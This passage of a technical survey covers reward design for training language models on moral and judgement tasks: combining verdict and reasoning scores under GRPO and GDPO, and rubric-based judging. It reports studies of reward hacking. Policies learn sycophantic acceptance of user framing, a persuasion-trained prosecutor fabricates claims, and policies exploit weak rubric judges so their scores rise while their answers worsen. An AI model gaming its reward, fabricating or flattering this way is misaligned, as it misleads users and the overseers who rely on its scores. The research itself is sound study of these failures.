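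For example, a user might ask, "Since Dana is a public official, is it fair to post her hours?" A policy that accepts the framing argues from that claim without checking whether Dana, a clinic receptionist, is a public official. The table's framing figures are the models' scores for their own answers. The larger judge flagged accepted framing far more often, but its rate also rose with training, from 54.3% of answers to 58.6%.

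The style of the arguments changed in ways the reward favoured, with "must" and "should" appearing more often and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty only compares the eight arguments in a group, so it doesn't discourage all eight from getting longer together.

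De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question. The examples in the prompt made the untrained model more decisive and much more accepting of the user's framing, which supports this explanation. The examples also show that consistent verdicts don't require training.

To test parts of the design, one further run also trained the private reasoning, and another used generated dilemmas instead of ones from novels. Both kept nearly all of the gain in consistency, but their sycophancy was 3.7 and 4.6 points higher than in the main run. Training the private reasoning recovered 2.1 points on the fables, though the policy still scored below the untrained model. It also made the policy accept the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

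The training changed the judge too, because it was the same model. On the human-written arguments, its preference reversed when the order was swapped in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Counting explicit ties, it left 47.3% of pairs unsettled, up from 33.5%. On the pairs that both versions settled, agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. The model therefore became a less consistent judge of arguments, even though it became more consistent about moral choices. If the same happened with its own arguments, the later stages of training would have had more ties and a weaker signal.

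The study covers one small model, with one run of each design. No person rated the trained policy's arguments, and no run used a separate, fixed judge. The results therefore can't show whether the problem comes from rewarding argument quality in general or from letting a model judge itself.

### Following an assigned moral framework

The tournament assigned the policy a framework but didn't check whether the policy's recommendation followed from that framework. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) did reward the recommendation. Each of its dilemmas offers two actions. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under three frameworks and chose an action for each. For the soldier, it chose killing under utilitarianism and refusing under both deontology (duty-based ethics) and virtue ethics.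 Once the trainer picks a framework, a program can check the policy's recommendation against Claude's choice under that framework.

The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, earns 3 points for the framework's action, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. It also earns 0.3 points for each word it uses from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. This bonus can't make a wrong action score higher than a right one, since a wrong action with the full bonus earns 1 point and a right action with no bonus earns 3. But when all four rollouts choose the same action, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO reinforces whichever rollout used the most listed words, even if its argument makes no sense.

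An and Du trained a separate model for each framework on 119 dilemmas and tested each model on 50 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethics model never scored above its starting 0.586.

These scores compare agreement with the three frameworks and can exaggerate small differences, so they shouldn't be read as percentages of correct choices. With a scaling setting of 0.1, for example, agreement rates of 60%, 40% and 40% would give the leading framework a score of 0.79. The researchers reported the best point in each run, which they chose using the test dilemmas themselves, and the deontological score fell after step 75. Every run included the word bonus, so the results don't show whether it helped.

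Even a perfect score would show only that the policy had learned Claude's interpretation of a framework, not that killing the wounded soldier is right.

Later projects replace the word list with an LLM judge. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the policy's moral reasoning, including whether the reasoning supports the chosen action, but nobody has checked those ratings against human moral judgements. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) uses rubrics that people wrote for each moral question. Using GPT-5 to apply the rubrics during training was too expensive, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to copy its scores. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 69% on the other.

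### Persuasive and sound justifications

A justification is persuasive if it leads readers to accept the verdict, and sound if its reasons are true and support the verdict. In these studies, rewarding human-like reasons improved verdicts, while rewarding arguments that a judge preferred did not. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, but a plausible explanation is that human critiques often point to a fact about the case, such as an error in one of the responses. The tournament judge compared arguments without any reference for what a good verdict would be.

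People can also reward persuasion by mistake. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences made answers look more correct to people, while their actual correctness stagnated or fell. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), similar training raised the share of responses rated perfect to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

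Rewarding only the verdict doesn't always make explanations worse. *SpeechCritic* (2026) trained a model to compare speech recordings and found that rewarding the verdict led it to cite more specific evidence from the audio. But the advantage appeared mainly when both models picked the wrong winner or at least one of the more detailed verdicts was wrong. *SpeechCritic* suggests the evaluation may have favoured detailed or persuasive explanations over reliable ones.

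Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded persuasion directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their policy played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence, and another model played a juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's probability of conviction over three turns, plus a small amount for correct format. With a juror who started at 10%, a 4-billion-parameter policy raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

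Sound arguments can persuade a model too. Logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and pressure. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found suggestive evidence that the substance of legal arguments, not just the rhetoric, influences model judges. The prosecutor's reward is flawed because it gives the same reward to a fabrication as to a logical argument that moves the juror equally far.

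Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 for each type of misconduct that a judge found in a trial. This cut the number of types used by more than half, but the policy ended up much less persuasive than without the penalty. False claims and distortions fell less than coercive tactics. One reason may be that the penalty counted each type only once, so after one fabricated claim, further ones did not increase the penalty.

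The team also trained the policy to recognise fabricated claims. It became almost perfect at spotting them, but it used about as many types of misconduct as before.

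## Combining the reward terms: weights, gates and normalisation

A program scores the verdict and a judge scores the reasoning, so each rollout has two scores, but GRPO can use only one. How the trainer combines them matters most when they disagree, as when a model reaches the right verdict for a poor reason or argues well for the wrong verdict.

This example uses four new rollouts on Dana's post, again labelled A to D. The verdict score $v$ is 1 if the verdict matches the experts' "violation" and 0 otherwise. The judge's score for the reasoning, $s$, runs from 0 to 1. The arithmetic would be the same for a score of the written justification. A and B have the right verdict, with reasoning scores of 0.2 and 0.8. C and D have the wrong verdict, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3.

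### Weighted sums

The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

$$r = w_v v + w_r s$$

| Rollout | Verdict | Reasoning | Reward at 0.6 and 0.4 | Advantage | Reward at 0.3 and 0.7 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −1.31 | 0.21 | −1.36 |

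B comes first and D last with either pair of weights, but A and C change places. With 0.3 and 0.7, the update makes the well-argued wrong verdict more likely and the badly argued right one less likely. A beats C when

$$w_v + 0.2\,w_r > 0.9\,w_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w_v > 0.7\,w_r$$

The 0.7 is the gap between their reasoning scores. If the weights add up to 1, the verdict needs a weight above about 0.41.

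The reasoning gap can never exceed 1, so giving the verdict the larger weight is enough to ensure that every right verdict scores higher than every wrong one. A smaller weight might make sense if the labels are unreliable. With two labels, A's verdict could also be a lucky guess, and C's might match the view of the three in ten moderators who disagree with the majority.

### Gates and products

A gate settles the order of A and C without any tuning. For example, the trainer can count the reasoning score only when the verdict is right. Alternatively, the trainer can multiply the two scores, or pay for a right verdict only if the reasoning reaches some minimum. The table gives the reward for each rollout, with the advantage in brackets:

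| Rollout | Sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | Reasoning counts only if the verdict is right | Product of the two scores | Right verdict pays 1 only if reasoning is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 (0.53) | 0.68 (0.68) | 0.20 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.58) |
| B | 0.92 (1.31) | 0.92 (1.27) | 0.80 (1.68) | 1 (1.73) |
| C | 0.36 (−0.53) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.76) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D | 0.12 (−1.31) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.76) | 0 (−0.58) |

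With the gate on the verdict, A beats C at any positive verdict weight. The product also puts A ahead of C, but A's advantage is slightly negative because B's reward is so much higher. With the product, a right verdict also gets no reward if the judge mistakenly scores its reasoning 0. With the minimum reasoning score, A gets no more reward than the two wrong answers.

All three methods discard the difference between C and D, which matters most on hard prompts. A policy that judges a certain kind of post correctly 20% of the time will get all four verdicts in a group wrong 41% of the time, and a gated reward then provides no signal. A weighted sum would still favour the best-argued rollout in the group.

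Whether that signal is worth keeping depends on why C scored 0.9. C's analysis may be sound except for a mistake at the end, or it may be a persuasive case for a false conclusion, and a judge that reads only the text may not be able to tell which.

Several rewards in earlier sections use gates of this kind. The model gets the bonus for matching a human critique only if its choice is correct, and AdaGuard's quality rating can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

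### Nominal and effective weights

A term's effective weight, meaning its influence on the advantages, depends on both its nominal weight in the formula and how much its scores vary within the group. For the four rollouts above, the verdict scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reasoning scores about 0.30. Multiplying by the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives standard deviations of 0.30 and about 0.12, so the ratio of effective weights is about 2.5 to 1, compared with a nominal ratio of 1.5 to 1.

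The difference is greatest when one term is the same for every response in the group. Suppose all four verdicts are right and the reasoning scores are 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80. The verdict term is then a constant, and $w_r$ only multiplies the reasoning scores. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. The advantages are therefore 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, whether $w_r$ is 0.4 or 0.001.

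A lead of 0.02 in the judge's score is worth 1.41 here, more than B received in the mixed group for being right and well argued. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same lead would be worth only 0.03 in the mixed group. If the judge's scores vary by 0.02 from one reading to the next, this update is based on noise.

Such groups become more common as the policy improves. A policy that is right 90% of the time gets all four verdicts right in 66% of its groups, and in those groups the judge alone determines the update. The reasoning term's share of the signal therefore grows during training, even though its weight is fixed.

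Other work describes the same effect in more general terms. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains models to plan vehicle routes, warns that GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation can distort the priorities a trainer sets through the scale of the rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound, other things being equal.

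*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division. This improved both the quality and the variety of open-ended answers when a learned reward model scored them, but made little difference when the reward was free of noise.

### Normalising each reward separately

A trainer can correct for unequal spreads by normalising each reward before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) computed a separate advantage for each reward and proved that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the total. The proof uses the true mean and standard deviation of each reward, which a trainer can only estimate from a small group of responses.

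Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at the chip company Nvidia. For each reward $k$ and rollout $i$, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) computes

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

It then normalises the totals $A_i$ across every rollout in the training batch, which keeps the advantages at a similar size however many rewards the trainer adds. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

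Their main example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the first rollout earns neither reward. If the second earns one, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, GRPO gives exactly the same advantages, because with two rollouts the division leaves only the order. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, before the batch step. (These figures divide by G − 1. Dividing by G, as in the other examples here, gives 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41.)

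The team compared the methods on calls to software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its average rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four. It led to fewer over-length answers in all 15.

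Simply leaving out the division did badly on the tool task, with 29.3% accuracy and no outputs in the right format. The reward for a correct call ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format term was probably too small to matter. This is consistent with the better results from leaving out the division under a learned reward model, since small differences in reward are worth amplifying when they come from an exact format check but not when they are mostly noise.

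Those tasks all had rewards that a program could check. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO with scores from LLM judges to train an image-captioning model at Apple. The judges scored how much of a caption was correct and useful, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it read. Training raised the model's score on DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. When the team instead added the rewards together and used ordinary GRPO, the score fell from 43.3 to 38.0.

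### Problems with separate normalisation

One of the GDPO paper's examples doesn't work as described. Three rollouts each earn one of two rewards. The first two rollouts earn the first reward, so its scores are (1, 1, 0), and the third earns the second reward, so its scores are (0, 0, 1). Every rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper says GDPO would preserve the difference by giving non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel and GDPO's advantages are also zero.

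If three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on reward 1 and (0, 0, 1) on reward 2, normalising each reward separately before adding them with equal weights doesn't separate the rollouts. The rewards normalise to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel exactly. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give (0.14, 0.14, −0.28), but ordinary GRPO would separate the rollouts too, because their weighted totals would be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

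Two rollouts that each earn a different one of two equally weighted rewards should arguably get the same advantage, because a trainer who sets equal weights has decided that it doesn't matter which reward a rollout earns. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO can't distinguish rollouts with the same weighted total. This loses information, but a weighted sum is meant to treat such rollouts as equal. GDPO also ends with one number per rollout, so it can produce ties too.

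Separate normalisation also changes how much weight the verdict needs to outweigh the reasoning. With equal weights, A beats C under a plain sum by 0.60 to 0.45. Under GDPO, A's advantage is −0.08 and C's is 0.08 before the batch step, so the well-argued wrong verdict wins. For A to win, the verdict weight must now exceed 1.15 times the reasoning weight, up from 0.7 times under the plain sum. This threshold depends on the spreads in each group, so giving the verdict the larger weight no longer guarantees that right verdicts win.

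Noise can make this much worse. Suppose that two verdicts are right and two are wrong, while the judge sees almost no difference in the reasoning. With equal weights:

| Verdict | Reasoning score | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.78 | 0.98 | −0.21 |
| Wrong | 0.82 | −0.98 | 0.21 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | −1.02 | −0.50 |

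The reasoning scores have little effect under GRPO. GDPO rescales them to have as much influence as the verdicts, so a difference of 0.04 is enough to make a wrong verdict more likely and a right one less likely. The batch step multiplies all four advantages by the same factor, so it can't correct their order. Small differences in the judge's scores dominate under GRPO only when the verdicts agree, but under GDPO they can rival the effect of the verdict in every group.

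GDPO does limit the damage in the group where every verdict is right. Because it applies the weights after normalising, a reasoning weight of 0.4 reduces the advantages of 1.41 and −1.41 to 0.57 and −0.57. The batch step then enlarges them again by an amount that depends on the other groups.

That step has a side effect, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out for a single reward. If only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch have any spread in their rewards, GDPO multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. The factor is about 3.2 when a tenth of the groups have any spread, and it grows as that share shrinks, so each remaining informative group has more influence on the update. The paper's method extends GDPO by adjusting each reward's weight as the policy masters it.

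*CorrGRPO* (2026) instead adjusts the normalisation for correlations between the rewards. When combined with GDPO, its correction multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards. *CorrGRPO* presents this as showing that the two methods are compatible, but does not claim that combining them always does better than GDPO alone.

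### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. In the mathematics runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, policies trained with either GRPO or GDPO learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell during that time.

The team tried to weaken the length reward by lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of over-length answers hardly changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25, and even then not on every test.

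Giving the length term a smaller weight may not help, partly because the other terms don't always offset it. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length term differs between answers, so it alone determines which ones are favoured, however small its weight. The exception is when the trainer discards such groups.

The team had more success with a gate that paid the length reward only for correct answers. At equal weights without the gate, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long right one. With the gate, the short wrong answer earns nothing. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME:

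| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, training made the model less accurate. Only GDPO with the gate improved on the untrained model, and it still removed most of the long answers. The gate raised GDPO's accuracy on the AIME by 4.6 points, which is between one and two of the test's 30 questions, although each figure averages 16 attempts per question. On the other four tests, adding the gate to GDPO raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points on two, lowered it slightly on one and left one unchanged.

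With the gate in place, changing the weights also had more predictable effects. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

In a judgement task, the easy reward could be format, length or a rubric item that a stock phrase satisfies. A policy can learn to mention the exception for criticising a public job long before it learns when the exception applies. If that rubric item counted only when the verdict was right, the phrase alone would receive no reward, but the item would also provide no signal in groups where every verdict is wrong.

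A badly placed gate can create a new shortcut. Ye and colleagues counted the score for good writing only if a caption's length was within a set range relative to the reference caption. When they set only an upper limit, at three times the reference length, the average length fell from 131 to 80 and DCScore fell to 39.4, below the untrained model's score. Short captions contain fewer mistakes, and the gate allowed them. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised DCScore to 54.0. But the captions then grew to an average length of 313 and did much worse in head-to-head comparisons, so the team lowered the upper limit to twice the reference length.

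### Weights in practice

Published weights vary widely, and so do the methods for choosing them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, trained a small model to name the emotions in short video clips. This involves weighing conflicting evidence, such as a calm face and a strained voice. The model proposes two explanations, compares them and then gives its answer. The reward has six terms, each scaled from 0 to 1:

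| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the emotions named | 4.0 |
| Valid format | 0.5 |
| Reasoning has the required comparison sections | 0.5 |
| Reasoning refers to the proposed explanations | 1.0 |
| Evidence cited in the reasoning appears in those explanations | 2.0 |
| Evidence matches human-checked descriptions of the clip | 2.0 |

Accuracy has the largest single weight, at 4.0, but the other five terms, which reward presentation and evidence, add up to 6.0. An answer that names the wrong emotions could therefore in principle outscore a correct answer that earns nothing on those five terms. The team chose the weights with a coarse search on validation data.

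The accuracy reward mattered most. With the full reward, the model's average score on the main test was 43.0. Removing the accuracy reward lowered the score by 4.6 points, removing the reward for matching human-checked descriptions lowered it by 3.8, and removing the reward for referring to the explanations lowered it by 2.7. Those three terms have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the losses differed proportionally much less than the weights did. The format terms probably lose much of their effective weight once every rollout follows the format.

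The reward also rounds the match with the human descriptions to 0, 0.5 or 1 to make training more stable. Rounding removes small differences that normalisation would otherwise inflate, except when two scores fall on either side of a cut-off.

The published formula for the accuracy term seems to contain a mistake. To discourage long lists, it multiplies the F1 score by the number of true emotions divided by the number the model names. This ratio exceeds 1 if the model names too few. If a clip has three emotions and the model names only one of them, its F1 of 0.5 becomes 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for naming all three. Scaling the term to a maximum of 1 might prevent the short answer from scoring higher, but the paper doesn't explain how it does the scaling.

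*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward weights during training. Its 14-billion-parameter model, from Amazon, compares two responses by writing out a discussion among several imagined judges. The model earns separate rewards for the outcome, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The quality reward is mostly for changes of mind that lead to the right verdict, and the efficiency reward is for holding a discussion only when it helps.

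Each reward has a target $\rho$. Every five steps, the trainer compares the target with the reward's current average $\bar R$ and calculates a new weight:

$$\tilde w = w\,\bigl(1 + \alpha(\rho - \bar R)\bigr), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,w + 0.7\,\tilde w$$

The rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 for a reward below its target and 0.1 for one above it. The outcome reward starts with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95, and its $\tilde w$ is kept between 3 and 10. If its average is 0.75, $\tilde w$ is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. If the gap between the average and the target stayed the same, the weight would pass 9 after nine updates, or 45 steps.

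The format weight starts at 2 and barely falls. The format reward's target is 0.99, so even perfect formatting exceeds it by only 0.01, and each update lowers the weight by less than 0.1%. In practice, the rule works by raising the weights of lagging rewards. It would do this whether a reward lags because the policy still has something to learn or because many of the labels are wrong or disputed.

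The team tested fixed and adaptive weights with both kinds of normalisation. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of paired responses for testing judges:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
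| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

GDPO did better than GRPO with both fixed and adaptive weights, which is the most direct evidence for GDPO on a judgement task. Switching from fixed to adaptive weights helped at least as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO, and GRPO with adaptive weights did slightly better than GDPO with fixed weights. The differences are only a few points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

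Qian and colleagues also removed three of the rewards one at a time. RewardBench accuracy fell to 88.2% without the discussion quality reward, 88.6% without the efficiency reward and 89.0% without the format reward. All three versions did worse than the model before reinforcement learning.

The effect of a format reward is less consistent across studies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 1 point for the right choice and a deduction of 0.5 for a bad format. A right choice in a bad format therefore still beat a wrong choice in a good one. They then repeated the reinforcement learning without the deduction:

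| Test | With the format reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| JudgeBench | 49.7% | 42.9% |
| RMB | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| RM-Bench | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| Right choices that an irrelevant cue turned wrong | 10.8% | 13.6% |

The first four rows measure agreement with reference labels. The last row measures how easily features such as extra length or a confident tone misled the judge, so a lower figure is better. Removing the format reward lowered agreement on two of the benchmarks, raised it on the other two and made the judge easier to mislead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without the format reward, the model tended to choose without reasoning first.

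On RM-Bench, removing the format reward raised this judge's score by 1.6 points but lowered JudgePanel's by 2.0. The two format rewards serve different purposes. JudgePanel's trainer has to find each imagined judge's verdict in the text before it can calculate the outcome, discussion and efficiency rewards, so a badly formatted rollout can corrupt those rewards too.

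## How rubric scores rise while answers get worse

A policy's rubric score can rise even though its answers don't improve. The judge may credit an item that the answer doesn't satisfy. For example, the item may require an explanation of why Dana's post falls outside the exception for criticising a public job, and the judge may credit a justification that only mentions the exception. The rubric may also omit something important, so that a justification can satisfy every item even though eight paragraphs of padding make its main reason hard to find. A better judge would withhold credit for the missing explanation, but it would still give the padded justification full marks.

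Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately at the data company Scale AI.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics, and the reward was the usual weighted share of satisfied items. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

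Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their majority verdict on 92% of rubric items in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, but it is much cheaper to run, which is partly why trainers still use judges like it.

If the training judge and the panel disagree when applying the same rubric to the same answer, the difference comes from the judging. A change in which answer the panel's models prefer with and without the rubric suggests that the rubric is responsible.

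### Credit for items that the answer doesn't satisfy

The team tested each policy every 25 training steps. An item counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

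Suppose the training judge newly credits three items in the rubric for Dana's post: naming the ban on urging contact (weight 1.0), explaining why the exception doesn't apply (0.7) and quoting the offending line (0.3). If all three reference judges reject only the explanation, the exploitation rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
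| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was false. The strong judge's false-credit rate was much lower but stayed above zero throughout. When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false-credit rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

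The rate covers only newly credited items, so it can be far higher than the judge's ordinary error rate. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all items. An item also counts as new if the policy loses credit for it and then regains it, so the rate reflects some random fluctuation as well as learning. The rise under the weak judge is therefore more informative than the starting level.

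The policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. The medical policy's reward, as scored by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, or very nearly the end.

Results were similar on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with clinicians' rubrics. The weak-judge policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about 20% of its gain (the paper reports 25%). The strong-judge policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

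### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit from the four main runs into three types. The examples here are invented, using Dana's post:

| Error | Share of cases | Rubric item | Justification that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound item is satisfied | 36.0% | Says that the post names a private person and asks readers to contact her | "The post names a private person." |
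| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the exception for criticising a public job doesn't apply | "The exception doesn't apply here." |
| The topic matches but the claim doesn't | 29.4% | Names the ban on urging contact as the rule broken | "The post breaks the harassment rule." |

The most common specific error, about a third of all cases, was crediting an item when the answer met only one of its several required parts. The judge did this despite instructions to credit an item only if the answer met every part.

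The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed during training, so the policies seem to have produced more of the same kinds of errors rather than new kinds. However, GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller version of it sorted them, so the similarity could partly reflect how those models describe errors.

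Newer judges still make such mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human-labelled checks of single rubric items. In one case, an assistant has hidden instructions to keep passwords secret and not to mention that rule. It refuses to reveal a password but cites the rule as its reason. The rubric item prohibits quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, but the judge marks it as satisfied because the assistant kept the password secret.

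The researchers scored judges by averaging their accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied items. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on records of coding work (89.4%). Human annotators scored about the same (94.5% and 90.5%). GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiment, scored 88.9% and 77.1%.

### How far to trust the panel

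The exploitation rate treats the panel as correct, so errors by the panel would distort it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 item labels per domain. They used macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies both satisfied and unsatisfied items. The panel's models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders in other studies. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

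By this measure, the strong training judge was as good as the panel, and the weak one was only about 3 to 7 points worse than the panel's members. But the experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained for hundreds of steps on a judge's rewards.

The team calls its exploitation rates conservative because a credit counts as false only if all three reference judges reject it. But the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts slightly less well than Claude Opus 4.6 did alone, scoring 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

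LLM judges from different companies may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges from three companies with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Three votes from different companies are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent votes. The measured exploitation rate is too high if all three models wrongly reject an item, and too low if they all accept a false credit.

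Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run per setting because of the cost, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The large difference between the weak and strong judges is more reliable than any exact percentage, especially since the HealthBench scores show the same pattern.

### A stopping signal that doesn't need a judge

Running three expensive models on every rubric item is often impractical. The team proposed a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how close the policy's ordinary answers are to the answers it would write if it could see the rubric.

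The trainer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and samples ten answers to each test question. The trainer then calculates how likely the policy would be to write each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap rises towards zero.

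Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target because the untrained model could already follow a rubric it had read. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a reward of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. The best policy trained with the weak judge reached only 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With the weak judge, the gap levelled off or fell midway through training, while the training judge's reward showed no such change. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's reward by at most 0.13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

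This signal can't detect problems with the rubric, because its target is an answer that follows the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

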